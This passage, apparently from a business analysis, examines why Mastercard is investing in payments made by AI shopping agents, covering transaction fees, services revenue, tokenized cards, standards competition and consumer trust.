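Mastercard earns money when people pay by card, and agents could increase the number of card payments. Digital Transactions (2026) reported that Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, sees "a transaction opportunity" because an agent might spread one shopper's basket over many merchants. For example, a shopper who would have bought shoes, socks and a bag from one shop makes three payments instead of one if an agent finds each item cheapest at a different shop. Fees that depend on the number of transactions would then rise, although total spending may fall.

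Mastercard also sells consulting, security and other services to banks and merchants. These brought in $4.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 41% of its revenue and up 19% from a year earlier. American Banker's *Mastercard makes agentic AI a star of its services strategy* reported in 2025 that the company's leaders expected the complexity of AI agents to increase demand for these services. A bank that doesn't know how to set its fraud rules for agents is a likely customer. Mastercard can therefore profit from preparing banks for agent payments even if few shoppers use them.

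Mastercard also has a defensive motive. An agent that chooses the shoes might also choose how to pay for them, and might choose a bank transfer or a stablecoin if the shop offered a discount. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to use tokens for the cards their customers have already chosen, which would keep the rewards and controls attached to those cards. If the parties settled in stablecoins instead, Mastercard would still have a role through Agent Pay for Machines.

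Phil Bruno, ACI's chief strategy and growth officer, called the networks' efforts "a land grab for infrastructure standards" that could keep shopping in their systems for decades. This explains the networks' hurry better than current demand does. If shops and AI companies build around one network's tokens and agent registry, a latecomer would have to persuade them to redo that work. Spending early makes sense, even with few users, if waiting would mean being left out once the service is widely used.

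### The argument that familiarity will create demand

Mastercard told Sataua that people's use of AI is "a matter of when, not if". Fourez, its chief digital officer, argues more cautiously in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) that consumers won't give an agent unrestricted authority at first, but may give it more after repeated purchases show that it can follow their preferences. A customer might approve every order for a few months, then let the agent buy groceries without approval, and later raise its spending limit.

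Payment habits do change. PYMNTS reported that contactless payments made up 81% of in-person purchases on Mastercard's network in the third quarter of 2026. But tapping a card saves only a few seconds, and the customer still makes every decision. Dan Coates, a product management director at ACI, doubts that shoppers want to delegate the decision: "We want to be the ones to make that final click." Coates is probably right about clothes, at least for people who enjoy shopping, but his argument is less convincing for routine purchases such as printer ink.

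Customers can also lose trust in an agent as they use it more. When given the same task three times, the models in Visa's shopping benchmark usually failed at least once. A regular grocery order should be much easier than those tasks, but a customer who has just returned a pair of toddler's shoes is unlikely to switch off approval for the next purchase.
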